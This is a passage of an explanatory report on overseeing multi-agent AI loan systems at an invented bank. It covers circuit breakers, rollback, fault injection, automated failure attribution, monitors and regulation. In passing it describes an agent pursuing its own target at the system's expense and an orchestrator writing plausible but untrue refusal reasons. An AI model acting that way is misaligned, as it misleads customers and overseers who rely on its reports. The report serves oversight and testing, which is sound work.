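A circuit breaker set three standard deviations above normal allows about 43 extra refusals a day, or 343 in all. A fault that adds 50 refusals a day trips it on roughly two days in three, but one that adds 20 has only about a 6% chance of tripping it on a given day. After 20 working days, the smaller fault has caused 400 wrongful refusals, and there is still about a one-in-three chance that it has not tripped the breaker.

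The bank can lower the limit or count over a longer period:

| Limit | False alarms | Chance of catching 20 extra refusals a day | Chance of catching 50 extra refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 extra in a day (two standard deviations) | About every two months | 26% each day | 91% each day |
| 43 extra in a day (three standard deviations) | About every three years | 6% each day | 67% each day |
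| 97 extra in five days (three standard deviations) | Less than once a decade | 53% each week | Almost certain each week |

A daily breaker and a weekly one work well together, since the daily one reacts quickly to large faults and the weekly one catches smaller ones. Real refusal rates change with the day of the week, advertising and the economy, so false alarms would be more common than in the table unless the bank allowed for these patterns.

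Some faults leave the total number of refusals unchanged. If a misread payslip format causes 25 wrongful refusals and 25 wrongful approvals, the bank still refuses 300 applications. Separate counts for each document format would help, though each extra count adds false alarms. Other faults can be detected without statistics. For example, a single approval without a fraud result should be enough to stop the process.

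Before restarting, staff should test cases like those that tripped the breaker, because a small random sample could miss the fault.

### Delays before irreversible actions

A breaker that counts refusals at the end of the day protects that day's customers only if their letters have not gone out. If the bank holds refusal letters overnight and the breaker trips at 350, staff can stop every letter and look for the 50 wrong ones. Without the delay, the breaker protects only customers who apply later.

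Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period before a transaction becomes final. The case for this is strongest when money or data leaves the bank, because the bank can then no longer reverse the action on its own.

The delay affects everyone, including the 300 customers a day whom the bank correctly refuses, who could otherwise have applied elsewhere sooner. If a customer needs the money that day, a long delay on an approved loan can do more harm than the error it guards against. The bank could send internal updates immediately, hold refusals overnight, and have a second program check urgent payments within minutes.

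### What rollback can and cannot undo

Rollback returns records and decisions to the last state known to be correct. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agent execution, distinguishes an agent's own information, which a system can always restore to an earlier state, from changes in the outside world, which it can only partly reverse. The bank can restore the nurse's correct income in the case file, but it cannot unsend a letter. If she lost a house because the loan did not arrive in time, correcting the file will not get it back.

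For such actions the bank needs compensating actions, new steps that repair as much of the effect as possible:

| Original action | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Record the wrong income | Restore the correct figure and find every record that used it | Decisions that other firms made from it |
| Send a refusal letter | Send a correction and a new offer | Worry, lost time or a missed purchase |
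| Pay a loan to the wrong person | Ask the receiving bank to return the money | Money that the recipient has already moved |

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, applied this idea to agents. They built on the saga, a method that the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and pairs each with a compensating action *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ. If step *j* fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

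*C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Suppose the bank opens a loan account, sets up the monthly repayments and then pays out the money. If the payout fails, the bank cancels the repayments and then closes the account. If it closed the account first, it might collect a repayment for an account that no longer exists. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on one another, so it can repair only the steps that the failure affects.

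Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on scheduling puzzles in which plans suddenly changed. In one, an accident delayed a wedding party's journey, and the model DeepSeek R1 had a driver leave for the airport at 1:00 p.m. although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions outside the model, so a new plan cannot rewrite them. A bank's orchestrator also needs such a log, because without one it might plan as if a letter it had already sent had never gone out.

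The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. Chang and Geng used models from March 2025 on a few puzzles and reported example schedules rather than success rates. Compensation in their travel-booking design also may not fully undo an action, because it reverses a flight booking by cancelling it "with applicable fees".

The compensating actions can also be wrong. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM uses a language model to generate their logic when it builds the workflow, and nobody can audit the rollback until after it has run. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes a system that keeps a log and reverses the most recent action first, without relying on a model to work out how to recover. For letters and payments, the bank's staff should write and test the compensating actions in advance.

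Restoring an old state can also repeat an action. If engineers return the orchestrator to a point before it paid out a loan, it may pay the loan out again. Wang and colleagues describe this problem in several recent systems and note that compensation, which means taking new actions to reverse earlier ones, works only if the necessary actions exist and succeed. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. The bank could then list every letter and payment that relied on the nurse's £2,300 instead of searching all its files. Few systems are ready for this kind of repair, since only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offer any rollback mechanism.

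### Stopping the system without stopping payments

When a fault is serious or its cause is unknown, staff may have to shut down the whole process. Reid and colleagues argue that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools or switch to manual work. Knight Capital's losses grew because it had no procedure for this.

A kill switch can also cause harm. In February 2026, some members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium gave the example of a switch that shuts off a faulty system but also impedes payments across the financial system. They also discussed how agents may act too fast for the usual escalation methods. That speed is a reason to automate stops, but it also leaves less time to check what else a stop will interrupt.

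The invented bank approves about 600 loans a day automatically. Suppose a fault lets criminals obtain 12 of these, each for £10,000. Stopping all payments for a day prevents a loss of £120,000 but delays 588 genuine customers. The stop is worthwhile if the delay costs each of them less than about £204 on average:

£120,000 / 588 ≈ £204

For most customers a day's delay costs much less than that, but someone about to complete a house purchase could lose thousands of pounds.

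The bank can avoid much of this harm by giving each function its own off switch. It could stop new decisions and hold the day's loan payments while customers' ordinary payments continue through software that does not depend on the orchestrator. If 100 of the 588 customers had a deadline that day, the ten reviewers could check and release those loans by hand, provided they set aside their normal referrals. This requires the bank to maintain a second way of making payments, give reviewers access to the original documents, and let them practise in advance.

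## Testing the whole workflow and tracing a fault

Every agent that handled the nurse's application could have passed its own tests. Suppose one team tests the intake agent on clear payslips, another tests the credit-score agent on correct incomes, and a third checks that the affordability agent subtracts bills correctly from the income in the case file. All three pass, but no team tests what happens when a payslip is blurred and the other two agents rely on the intake agent's reading of it.

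*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". It describes six kinds of failure that can arise between agents even when one organisation controls them all. Four have already appeared in the loan process: cascading errors, lost or misread messages, similar models that fail together, and agents that reinforce one another's mistakes. In the other two, an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, or pursues its own target at the expense of the whole system. For example, a fraud agent judged only on the frauds it misses might send far too many cases to the reviewers.

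Separate tests are still useful because they take little effort and show which part needs work. According to the Bank of England's minutes for June 2026, members of the AI Consortium recommended testing both the whole system and its individual elements. They also noted that the models in a system can change independently of one another.

### Mapping dependencies and inserting faults

Before launch, the bank needs a map of what each step relies on. The law also requires this for some services. For every item in the case file, the map shows which step writes it, which steps read it and where else the bank copies it. The entry for income, for example, runs from the payslip to the intake agent, then to the credit score, the affordability check, the decision, the letter and the customer's permanent record. The map also lists the shared services that each step uses.

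Testers then insert a known fault at one step and use the map to look for its effects. They need a fault-free run on the same input for comparison. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses this comparison in a set of 275 test runs covering five agent systems and ten kinds of fault.

Suppose the bank takes 200 old applications from customers with regular extra pay. It processes them once normally and once with a small program that deletes the extra pay from the case file:

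| Effect of the missing pay | Applications out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Credit score uses the wrong income | 196 |
| Affordability check uses the wrong income | 188 |
| Decision changes | 66 |
| Decision changes and no member of staff sees the case | 54 |

The fault therefore causes an unseen wrong decision in 27% of the applications it touches. If 50 of the bank's 1,000 daily applications have such a payslip, that is

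50 × 27% = 13.5

customers a day, or 270 a month.

An agent can treat the same file differently on two occasions, so some decisions might differ without any fault. The testers should repeat the normal run to measure this variation. If two normal runs disagree on four decisions, the missing pay still explains most of the 66 changes. Reid and colleagues (2026) note that in many settings, consistent success over repeated trials matters more than the ability to succeed under given conditions.

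The bank then repeats the exercise under harder conditions:

| Test | What testers insert | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| Two faults | Missing pay and an empty list of fraud warnings | Wrong decisions that neither fault causes alone |
| Slow provider | Credit reports that take 60 seconds instead of two | Repeated requests; decisions made without a score |
| Overloaded review queue | 130 referrals a day for a week, some with planted errors | Errors that reviewers miss; cases the orchestrator decides without waiting |

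Software for such tests already exists. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can delay a model's answer, make a request time out or simulate a provider's rate limit. The tool labels planted faults in the run's log so testers can tell them from real ones.

### Faults that raise no alarm

The choice of fault to test matters because some faults are harder to notice than others. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with messages between agents in an experiment of more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. When the fault removed only part of a message, that share was 76.2%. A bank that tests only for messages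 that never arrive would miss these partial losses, which are the faults most like the nurse's lost note.

The arrangement of the agents also made a large difference. With a fault inserted, agents in a flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% in a chain and 3.2% in a hierarchy. Most of this advantage came when one agent passed evidence to another that had to verify it or make a decision, because the evidence could often take another path in the flat arrangement. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19–27% of the failed runs that the team compared, while switching the language model rescued at most 4.5%.

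These success rates come from runs with deliberate faults, so they do not predict how often a loan process would fail. They do suggest an easy improvement for the bank, which is to have the orchestrator read the fraud result directly from the fraud system as well as from the fraud agent's message. This second path would not help in every case, because Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when the same fault reached every path.

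### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend in their 2025 report that organisations test in stages, with each stage allowing a little more potential harm than the last. They also advise combining evidence from simulations, records of real use, comparisons with a baseline, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. Organisations should ask whether each test measures what it is supposed to measure and whether its results match what happens in practice.

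The bank could apply this advice as follows:

1. Process invented applications, including forged and unreadable documents.
2. Process old applications and compare the decisions with the known right answers.
3. Process live applications alongside the existing system, without sending the orchestrator's decisions to customers.
4. Let the orchestrator decide 20 applications a day, with a reviewer checking each one before the letter goes out.
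5. Increase the number gradually, and return to an earlier stage if errors rise.

Even careful staging will miss rare failures. If a failure affects one application in 10,000, the bank has to process about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it once:

1 − 0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 95%

That is six weeks of applications, for a failure that would affect two customers a month. Combinations of faults are even harder to test. Twenty known faults form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testing each combination on 200 applications takes 38,000 runs for the pairs and another 228,000 for the groups of three. These runs would cover only faults that someone had already thought of.

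Practitioners have similar worries. In April 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and the FCA held a workshop with more than 30 people from banks, regulators and universities. Goel reports in *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* that, in an anonymous poll, participants chose failures that become visible only in live, interconnected environments as the most underestimated risk. They considered stress tests and adversarial tests more informative than benchmarks. Some doubted that multi-agent systems were worth the trouble compared with simpler designs.

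At the workshop, a panel of three current or former heads of model risk at large financial firms noted that people cannot write or review enough test cases, so firms need to generate tests automatically. But a language model that can judge a summary may be a poor judge of an agent's decisions. Slow testing is also risky because staff may find ways around it.

Workshop participants also named timely detection of harmful failures as one of the hardest things to establish. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show why in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their monitor compares signals inside the language model with those from successful runs. If 1% of runs fail and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of good runs, only 6% of its alerts are real failures. At that failure rate, nine of the bank's 900 automatic decisions a day would be failures. The monitor would find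 about six of them, but it would raise about 95 alerts, and the reviewers have time for only 20. Naagarajan and Streif therefore suggest using such a monitor to choose which cases people check first. However, a bank that rents a closed model usually cannot see the internal signals this monitor needs.

The bank can rerun its test applications after each update the supplier announces, and run a few every day to catch the effects of unannounced updates. This works only for cases like those in the test set. If a payslip format appears in 0.5% of applications, a random test set of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, an update that stops the system from reading that format correctly would pass the test and affect five applicants a day. Goel notes that when a supplier controls the steps inside its product, the firm may be able to compare only the product's inputs and outputs.

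### What to record at each hand-off

When a fault reaches customers, investigators depend on what the bank recorded at the time. The table shows a useful record of one hand-off in the nurse's case, in which the orchestrator requested a credit score.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The full case file, with the note about a second amount |
| Output | A short request giving an income of £2,300, without the note |
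| Model version | The dated version of the base model, and the version of the orchestrator's instructions |
| Source data | The payslip image and the version of the case file |
| Permission | May read the case file and request a score; may not change the income |
| Who acted | The orchestrator; no member of staff |

With the input and output side by side, an investigator can see that the note disappeared at this hand-off. A log of outputs alone would show the £2,300 but not that the orchestrator had received a warning about it. If a reviewer had approved the request, the last field would contain their name and what the screen showed them.

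*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a full record helps in tracing faults, using 220 failed runs. An automatic investigator found the exact faulty step in 30% of cases with the full record, but in only 17% without the inputs and the system description. It named the responsible agent in 66% of cases with the full record and 54% without them. Chen and colleagues also judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in an older collection that recorded only outputs.

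Full records contain payslips, debts and other personal details, so the bank has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. It also has to keep the documents as they were at the time, because a link to the customer's current record won't show the original income if someone has since corrected it.

### Replaying the nurse's application

The nurse complains, and the bank opens an investigation. Investigators load her application into a separate copy of the loan process that cannot send letters, move money or request new credit reports. They first replay it unchanged several times to confirm that the refusal recurs. Then they work backwards from the decision, correcting one step at a time. Each time, they keep the earlier steps as recorded and rerun the later ones.

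| What investigators change | Probability of default | Left each month | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.9% | £50 | Refuse |
| An ordinary program applies the lending rules in place of the orchestrator | 11.9% | £50 | Refuse |
| Affordability agent receives an income of £3,200 | 11.9% | £950 | Refer, because the results conflict |
| Credit-score agent receives an income of £3,200 | 4.7% | £50 | Refer, because the results conflict |
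| Intake agent's case file gives an income of £3,200 | 4.7% | £950 | Approve |

The orchestrator applied the rules correctly. Correcting either check alone leaves the other with the wrong income, and only a correct case file leads to approval. Investigators then give the intake agent a clear scan of the same payslip, and it reads £3,200. The seed error is therefore the intake agent's misreading, which the poor scan triggered.

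Telling the affordability agent to check the income against the bank statements would also have prevented the refusal. Whether the missing check counts as a cause depends on the definition. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction turns failure into success, and choose the earliest if there are several. The intake agent is responsible by that rule. Chen and colleagues instead assign a failure to a later agent if catching the mistake was that agent's job. It was not the affordability agent's job, because whoever wrote the instructions had left the check out. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts can defend different answers, and it scores automatic methods against several perspectives. In practice, the bank should repair both the reading of poor scans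 and the missing check.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs in which an agent served simulated airline and retail customers. They could identify an action that made the right result impossible in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early. Similarly, if the orchestrator omits the fraud check in the loan process, every recorded step may be correct, so investigators also need to compare the record with a list of the steps that should have run.

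### Automatic fault attribution

Tracing a fault by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failed runs from 127 systems of agents, which took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15–30% of the labels. When the team gave language models the same job in 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

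Results have improved considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a language model draw a graph of how each step used earlier ones, mark suspicious steps and follow their effects forwards and backwards. This method found the exact step in just over half of the runs in Zhang and colleagues' collection, and did better on a newer set with deliberately planted errors. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) and *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) both found that much longer runs remain difficult, using a set that averages 156 steps per run.

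| Study | Failed runs tested | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 long runs | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | The same 1,140 | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The 80.3% is a modest gain, because a model shown the whole record found about 70% of the planted errors. The 85.4% comes from only 89 of the 300 runs.

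Better base models explain part of the progress. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to identify the faulty step without any special method. GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4% of the shorter runs in Zhang and colleagues' collection. On the longer runs, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found it in 39.3%.

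Making the model keep searching for causes also helps. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) tested Opus 4.8 on 50 failures with very large records, using an F1 score that falls when the model misses causes or names false ones. A method that kept the model searching raised the score from 0.471 to 0.608, while merely letting the model continue raised it only to 0.479.

High scores can also come from the way people label failures. In several of the test sets that Naagarajan and Streif built, a rule that always blamed the last step was right 67–96% of the time. That rule does poorly on Zhang and colleagues' collection, so it cannot explain the recent gains there, but a bank should compare any product it buys with a simple rule like this.

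Many of these tests also gave the investigator the right answer to the original task, which a bank often doesn't have. Without it, the step accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Letting the investigator rerun the system raised accuracy slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, when the right answer was available.

The loan process has few steps, so its records are more like those of the shorter runs. Even for short runs, an automatic answer is best used to choose which step to replay first. If that step is the intake agent's, investigators can correct the case file, replay the process and see within minutes whether the decision changes.

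### Preparing the response

Staff who discover a fault while customers are waiting have little time to design a response. A working group of the AI Consortium has proposed four steps that firms could prepare in advance, according to the Bank of England's June 2026 minutes. The examples apply them to the misread payslips:

1. **Identify the type of failure.** A wrong fact has entered a record that several steps use.
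2. **Detect it by observable signs.** Refusals rise for one payslip format, or recorded incomes fall below the salary payments on bank statements.
3. **Gather the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis.** For ten refused applications, staff collect the payslip, the case file and the model version.
4. **Apply prepared controls.** The bank holds every automatic refusal that involves this format and sends urgent cases to reviewers.

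In a real incident, the signs will usually appear before anyone knows the type of failure. Starting with the type makes more sense for planning, when the bank can list the signs, evidence and controls for each known type. Asking for the minimum evidence also matters, because a full investigation of the cause could take days while wrong letters continue to go out.

The working group included failures outside the base model, such as those in prompts or the documents an agent retrieves. Another group in the Consortium warned that some errors may spread slowly across several firms and be noticed only when someone compares the firms. If many lenders' agents misread the same payslip format, each lender might see only a small rise in refusals.

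### Finding and correcting every affected case

Correcting the nurse's income repairs only one case. Most of the other affected customers will never complain, so the bank has to find their cases by searching for the cause. It can search its records for every application with the same payslip format and the same version of the intake agent. After a month, this search might find 1,000 of the 20,000 applications. The bank rereads those payslips with the repaired agent, compares the results with salary payments where it can, and reruns the later steps. If the share of wrong decisions is the same as in the test before launch, 270 automatic refusals should have been approvals.

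The search could be too narrow, for example if the agent also misreads a second format. Staff can partly guard against this by checking 300 random applications from the other 19,000. If they find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 1% of those applications, but that could still mean up to 190 customers.

The next step is to find copies of the wrong income, using the dependency map to list where it could have gone and the source-data field in each log entry to confirm where it went. Besides customer records and the reviews that use them, copies may be in notes in the agents' shared memory and in the data on old loans that the bank uses to refit its credit model. Before correcting the copies, the bank should pause copying between these systems and correct the original, or an automatic update may put the wrong figure back. It should also keep the old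 value, marked as wrong, so that later investigators can understand the decisions based on it.

Rollback can restore the records, but a person may need to reopen the decisions. The nurse may have borrowed elsewhere since the refusal, and she might not be able to afford a second loan. The bank should tell her what went wrong and offer a new decision based on her current finances. If a fault had inflated incomes instead, customers who had already spent their loans might need lower repayments rather than a demand for the money back.

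Reviewers have 20 spare places a day, so handling all 270 cases would take them 14 working days. The bank could shorten the wait for people with urgent needs by asking all 270 whether they have a deadline.

Finally, testers add the nurse's payslip to the test set and reinsert the original fault. If about 54 of the 200 applications still receive a wrong decision that no staff member sees, the bank has corrected its customers' records but left the workflow just as vulnerable to another missing payment.

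## What regulators require and who is accountable

The UK has no law for AI orchestrators. The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI and relies on its existing rules, most of which apply whatever technology a firm uses. Some rules cover a single model, others a firm's whole process or a supplier that many firms share. A fault in the loan process can therefore break several rules at once, or do harm without clearly breaking any.

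### The UK rules

| Rule | What it covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk principles (SS1/23) | Individual models and the links between them | Keep an inventory of models and have independent staff test them |
| Operational resilience | The whole process | Keep disruption to important services within a set limit |
| Consumer Duty | The whole process, judged by what happens to customers | Act to deliver good outcomes and avoid causing foreseeable harm |
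| Senior Managers Regime | The whole process, through named people | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches |
| Critical third parties regime | Suppliers that many firms share | The supplier has to satisfy the regulators |

SS1/23 comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 and formally applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It suits the invented bank's statistical credit model because independent staff can check that model against old loans. But the credit model worked correctly in the nurse's case, since 11.9% was the right answer for an income of £2,300. SS1/23 defines a model broadly enough to include many agents, and the PRA expects banks to understand how their models depend on one another. A bank that tests each model separately could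 still miss the error in the nurse's case.

The operational resilience rules cover more of the process. Mills explains that a firm first identifies its important business services, which are those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to consumers or threaten the market. It sets an impact tolerance for each service, a limit on how long a disruption can last. It then maps what the service depends on and tests whether it can stay within the limit.

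The hypothetical bank might allow two working days for loan decisions and two hours for reports of stolen identity. If its model provider is down for half a working day, identity reports will exceed their limit unless staff can handle them manually, though loan decisions will stay within theirs.

A time limit doesn't help the nurse, because the refusal reaches her on time. Firms must set a time limit but can add other measures, so the bank could also set a limit of, say, 50 wrong decisions, though it would still need a way to count the unseen ones. A fault like the one in the bank's test, which causes 13.5 unseen wrong decisions a day, would exceed that limit on the fourth day.

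The Consumer Duty comes closest to covering her case. It requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm, not every error, so a single misread scan probably doesn't breach it, but blurred payslips are easy to foresee. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA expects firms to test outcomes for customers with different characteristics and to monitor those outcomes so that they can deal with problems quickly. For the bank, that would mean testing applications from people with shift pay and checking whether it refuses them unusually often.

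Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named person is accountable for each main area of the business. The FCA said in November 2026 that this person must take reasonable steps to understand the risks of AI, oversee it effectively and make sure staff can escalate problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* notes that the FCA can impose fines and ban people from regulated work.

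The manager responsible for loans should be able to explain why the affordability agent ignored the income on the nurse's bank statements, who approved that instruction and how the bank tested it, but does not have to read her payslip. Lawyers at Skadden warn that simply stating that a person is in the loop is unlikely to be enough (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*).

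Managers have asked for more detail about what counts as reasonable. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the assurance it expects from managers, according to the software company Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026). In October the FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) points out that the FCA calls its examples of good practice illustrative and non-exhaustive, so they do not set a fixed standard for managers.

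### Suppliers that many firms share

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. The first four, designated in July 2026, were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* reported. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November.

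UK regulators can require critical third parties (CTPs), such as cloud providers, to test their response to severe scenarios, assess themselves, and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The regulators oversee only the CTP services that matter to the whole financial sector (The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*).

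None of the nine is a specialist developer of language models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If the invented bank buys its base model directly from one of those developers, the regime does not cover that supplier. If it rents the same model through a designated cloud company, the regime covers the model only if regulators treat that service as systemic. The trade body UK Finance notes that the Bank of England also expects resilience from important technology suppliers outside the regime, but the invented bank would have to secure this through its own contract.

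Designation does not prevent outages. On 20 October 2026, three months after Google Cloud was designated, a fault at its London data centre disrupted several banks. Most of the digital bank Revolut's services, including card payments and cash withdrawals, were wholly or partly unavailable, according to The Business Times' *Google Cloud services down in UK*.

A bank must still manage its own suppliers, even those designated as critical. From 2027, firms will also have to give regulators more detail about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. Those reports could show how many lenders depend on the same base model, which no lender can find out alone.

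### The EU's rules on technology, credit scores and automated decisions

If the bank also lent in the EU, it would have to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA covers the technology behind a firm's whole process. Firms must manage and test that technology, keep a register of technology suppliers and plan how to leave the important ones. A firm must send regulators a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. European regulators also directly oversee 19 critical technology suppliers.

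Like the UK's operational resilience rules, DORA deals mainly with outages and security. This is a weakness in the nurse's case, because her application went through a system that was running normally.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by their purpose. A system that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score is high-risk, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. High-risk systems need risk management, good data, automatic logs and effective human oversight.

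In the loan process, the credit-score agent would be high-risk. The orchestrator very probably would be too, because it combines the results into a lending decision. The fraud agent would fall under the exception, even though a mistaken fraud warning can also lead to a refusal.

The intake agent is harder to classify. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured documents into structured data. An agent that copies figures from payslips might qualify if the bank could treat it as a separate system, even though the error that started the cascade in the nurse's case came from that agent. Classifying the whole workflow as one high-risk system would prevent the intake agent from being exempted separately.

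The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. A lender has to check the amended Act before relying on either date.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that a computer makes alone. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. Even then, the person can ask for human review, give their own view and contest the result.

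In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as such a decision. A lender had refused a German applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency would not reveal the factors and their weights. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

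The court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the agency, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not count as the decision-maker, and the lender, which made the final decision, often could not explain the score.

The nurse's probability of default was above the invented bank's limit, so the score alone was enough for a refusal. Under the judgment, the score could count as the decision even though the orchestrator sent the letter. Adding a reviewer would not necessarily change this, because the bank would still be relying heavily on the score if the reviewer always followed it.

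UK courts do not have to follow the judgment, and UK law has since diverged from it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions that do not use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The firm still has to tell customers about the decision and let them challenge it and get a person to review it.

### Refusal letters in the United States and guidance in Singapore

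In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally requires a lender to respond within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not specific enough.

The nurse's letter would probably satisfy this rule, because the bank did refuse her for having too little income. Regulation B does not require the letter to include the £2,300, which would have shown her the mistake at once. Even so, a letter that gives income as the reason gives her a better chance of challenging the refusal than one that mentions only "our lending criteria".

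The reasons must also describe the factors the lender actually used. An orchestrator that writes its own letters could give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. To prevent this, an ordinary program could copy the reasons from the recorded results into the letter.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a refusal relies on a credit report. The lender has to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that they have a right to get a free copy and dispute errors. This would help the applicant whose file the agency had merged with a stranger's, since neither the fraud agent nor the credit-score agent could detect that mistake.

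The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set the standard for managing model risk in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7. They told banks to develop models carefully, have independent experts challenge them and give someone clear responsibility for them. They also warned that models can depend on one another or share the same data and assumptions, which is the problem with the bank's fraud and credit checks. US regulators began reconsidering the guidance in 2025, so a bank has to confirm which version applies and whether it covers agents built on language models.

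In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, covering AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess how much each use matters, based on its possible impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They would then apply suitable controls from design to retirement, including human oversight, testing and checks on suppliers. The authority proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt after it issues the final guidelines.

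Under this approach, the invented bank could record its orchestrator as one highly important use of AI instead of five smaller ones. The guidelines would still apply to each firm separately, so they would not reveal that many lenders share a faulty base model.

### Who answers when several parties contributed

Suppose an update to the base model makes the intake agent count pension contributions as extra income. The bank does not rerun its tests. One application reaches a reviewer, who approves it without opening the payslip, and the customer receives a loan she cannot afford. In the UK, responsibility would divide roughly as follows:

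| Party | What it did wrong | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Changed the model without adequate notice | The bank, if the contract allows |
| Bank | Did not test the update | The customer and the regulators |
| Senior manager | Had no plan for handling updates | The regulators and the bank |
| Reviewer | Approved the loan without checking the payslip | The bank and, in serious cases, the regulators |

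The customer can complain to the bank without working out which of them caused the error. If the bank's answer does not satisfy her, she can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The FCA holds regulated firms responsible whether they build an AI system or buy it. Legal 500 reports that the Competition and Markets Authority takes the same view of suppliers under consumer law.

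The bank can then try to recover its costs from the provider. Suppose it pays 200 customers £2,000 each, or £400,000 in total, but its contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees of £150,000. The bank bears at least £250,000 even if the provider was entirely at fault. It may recover nothing if the contract lets the provider change the model without notice.

EU law gives the bank another reason not to rely on its supplier. Under the AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use counts as that system's provider, even if it rents the underlying model. The bank would therefore have most of the duties for its credit-score agent, while the model developer would have separate, lighter duties for the general-purpose model.

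The reviewer made a mistake, and the FCA's conduct rules require most bank staff to act with due skill, care and diligence. But the reviewer is less at fault if the payslip was in another system and the screen recommended approval. An investigation that stopped at the reviewer would leave the untested update in place for everyone else.

The senior manager's accountability becomes less clear as the orchestrator does more. Mills agrees with firms that the Senior Managers Regime should stay as it is, but warns that opaque systems and gradual changes in models could make it hard to identify who was really in control. A written record of who approved each update, and on what evidence, would reduce that problem.

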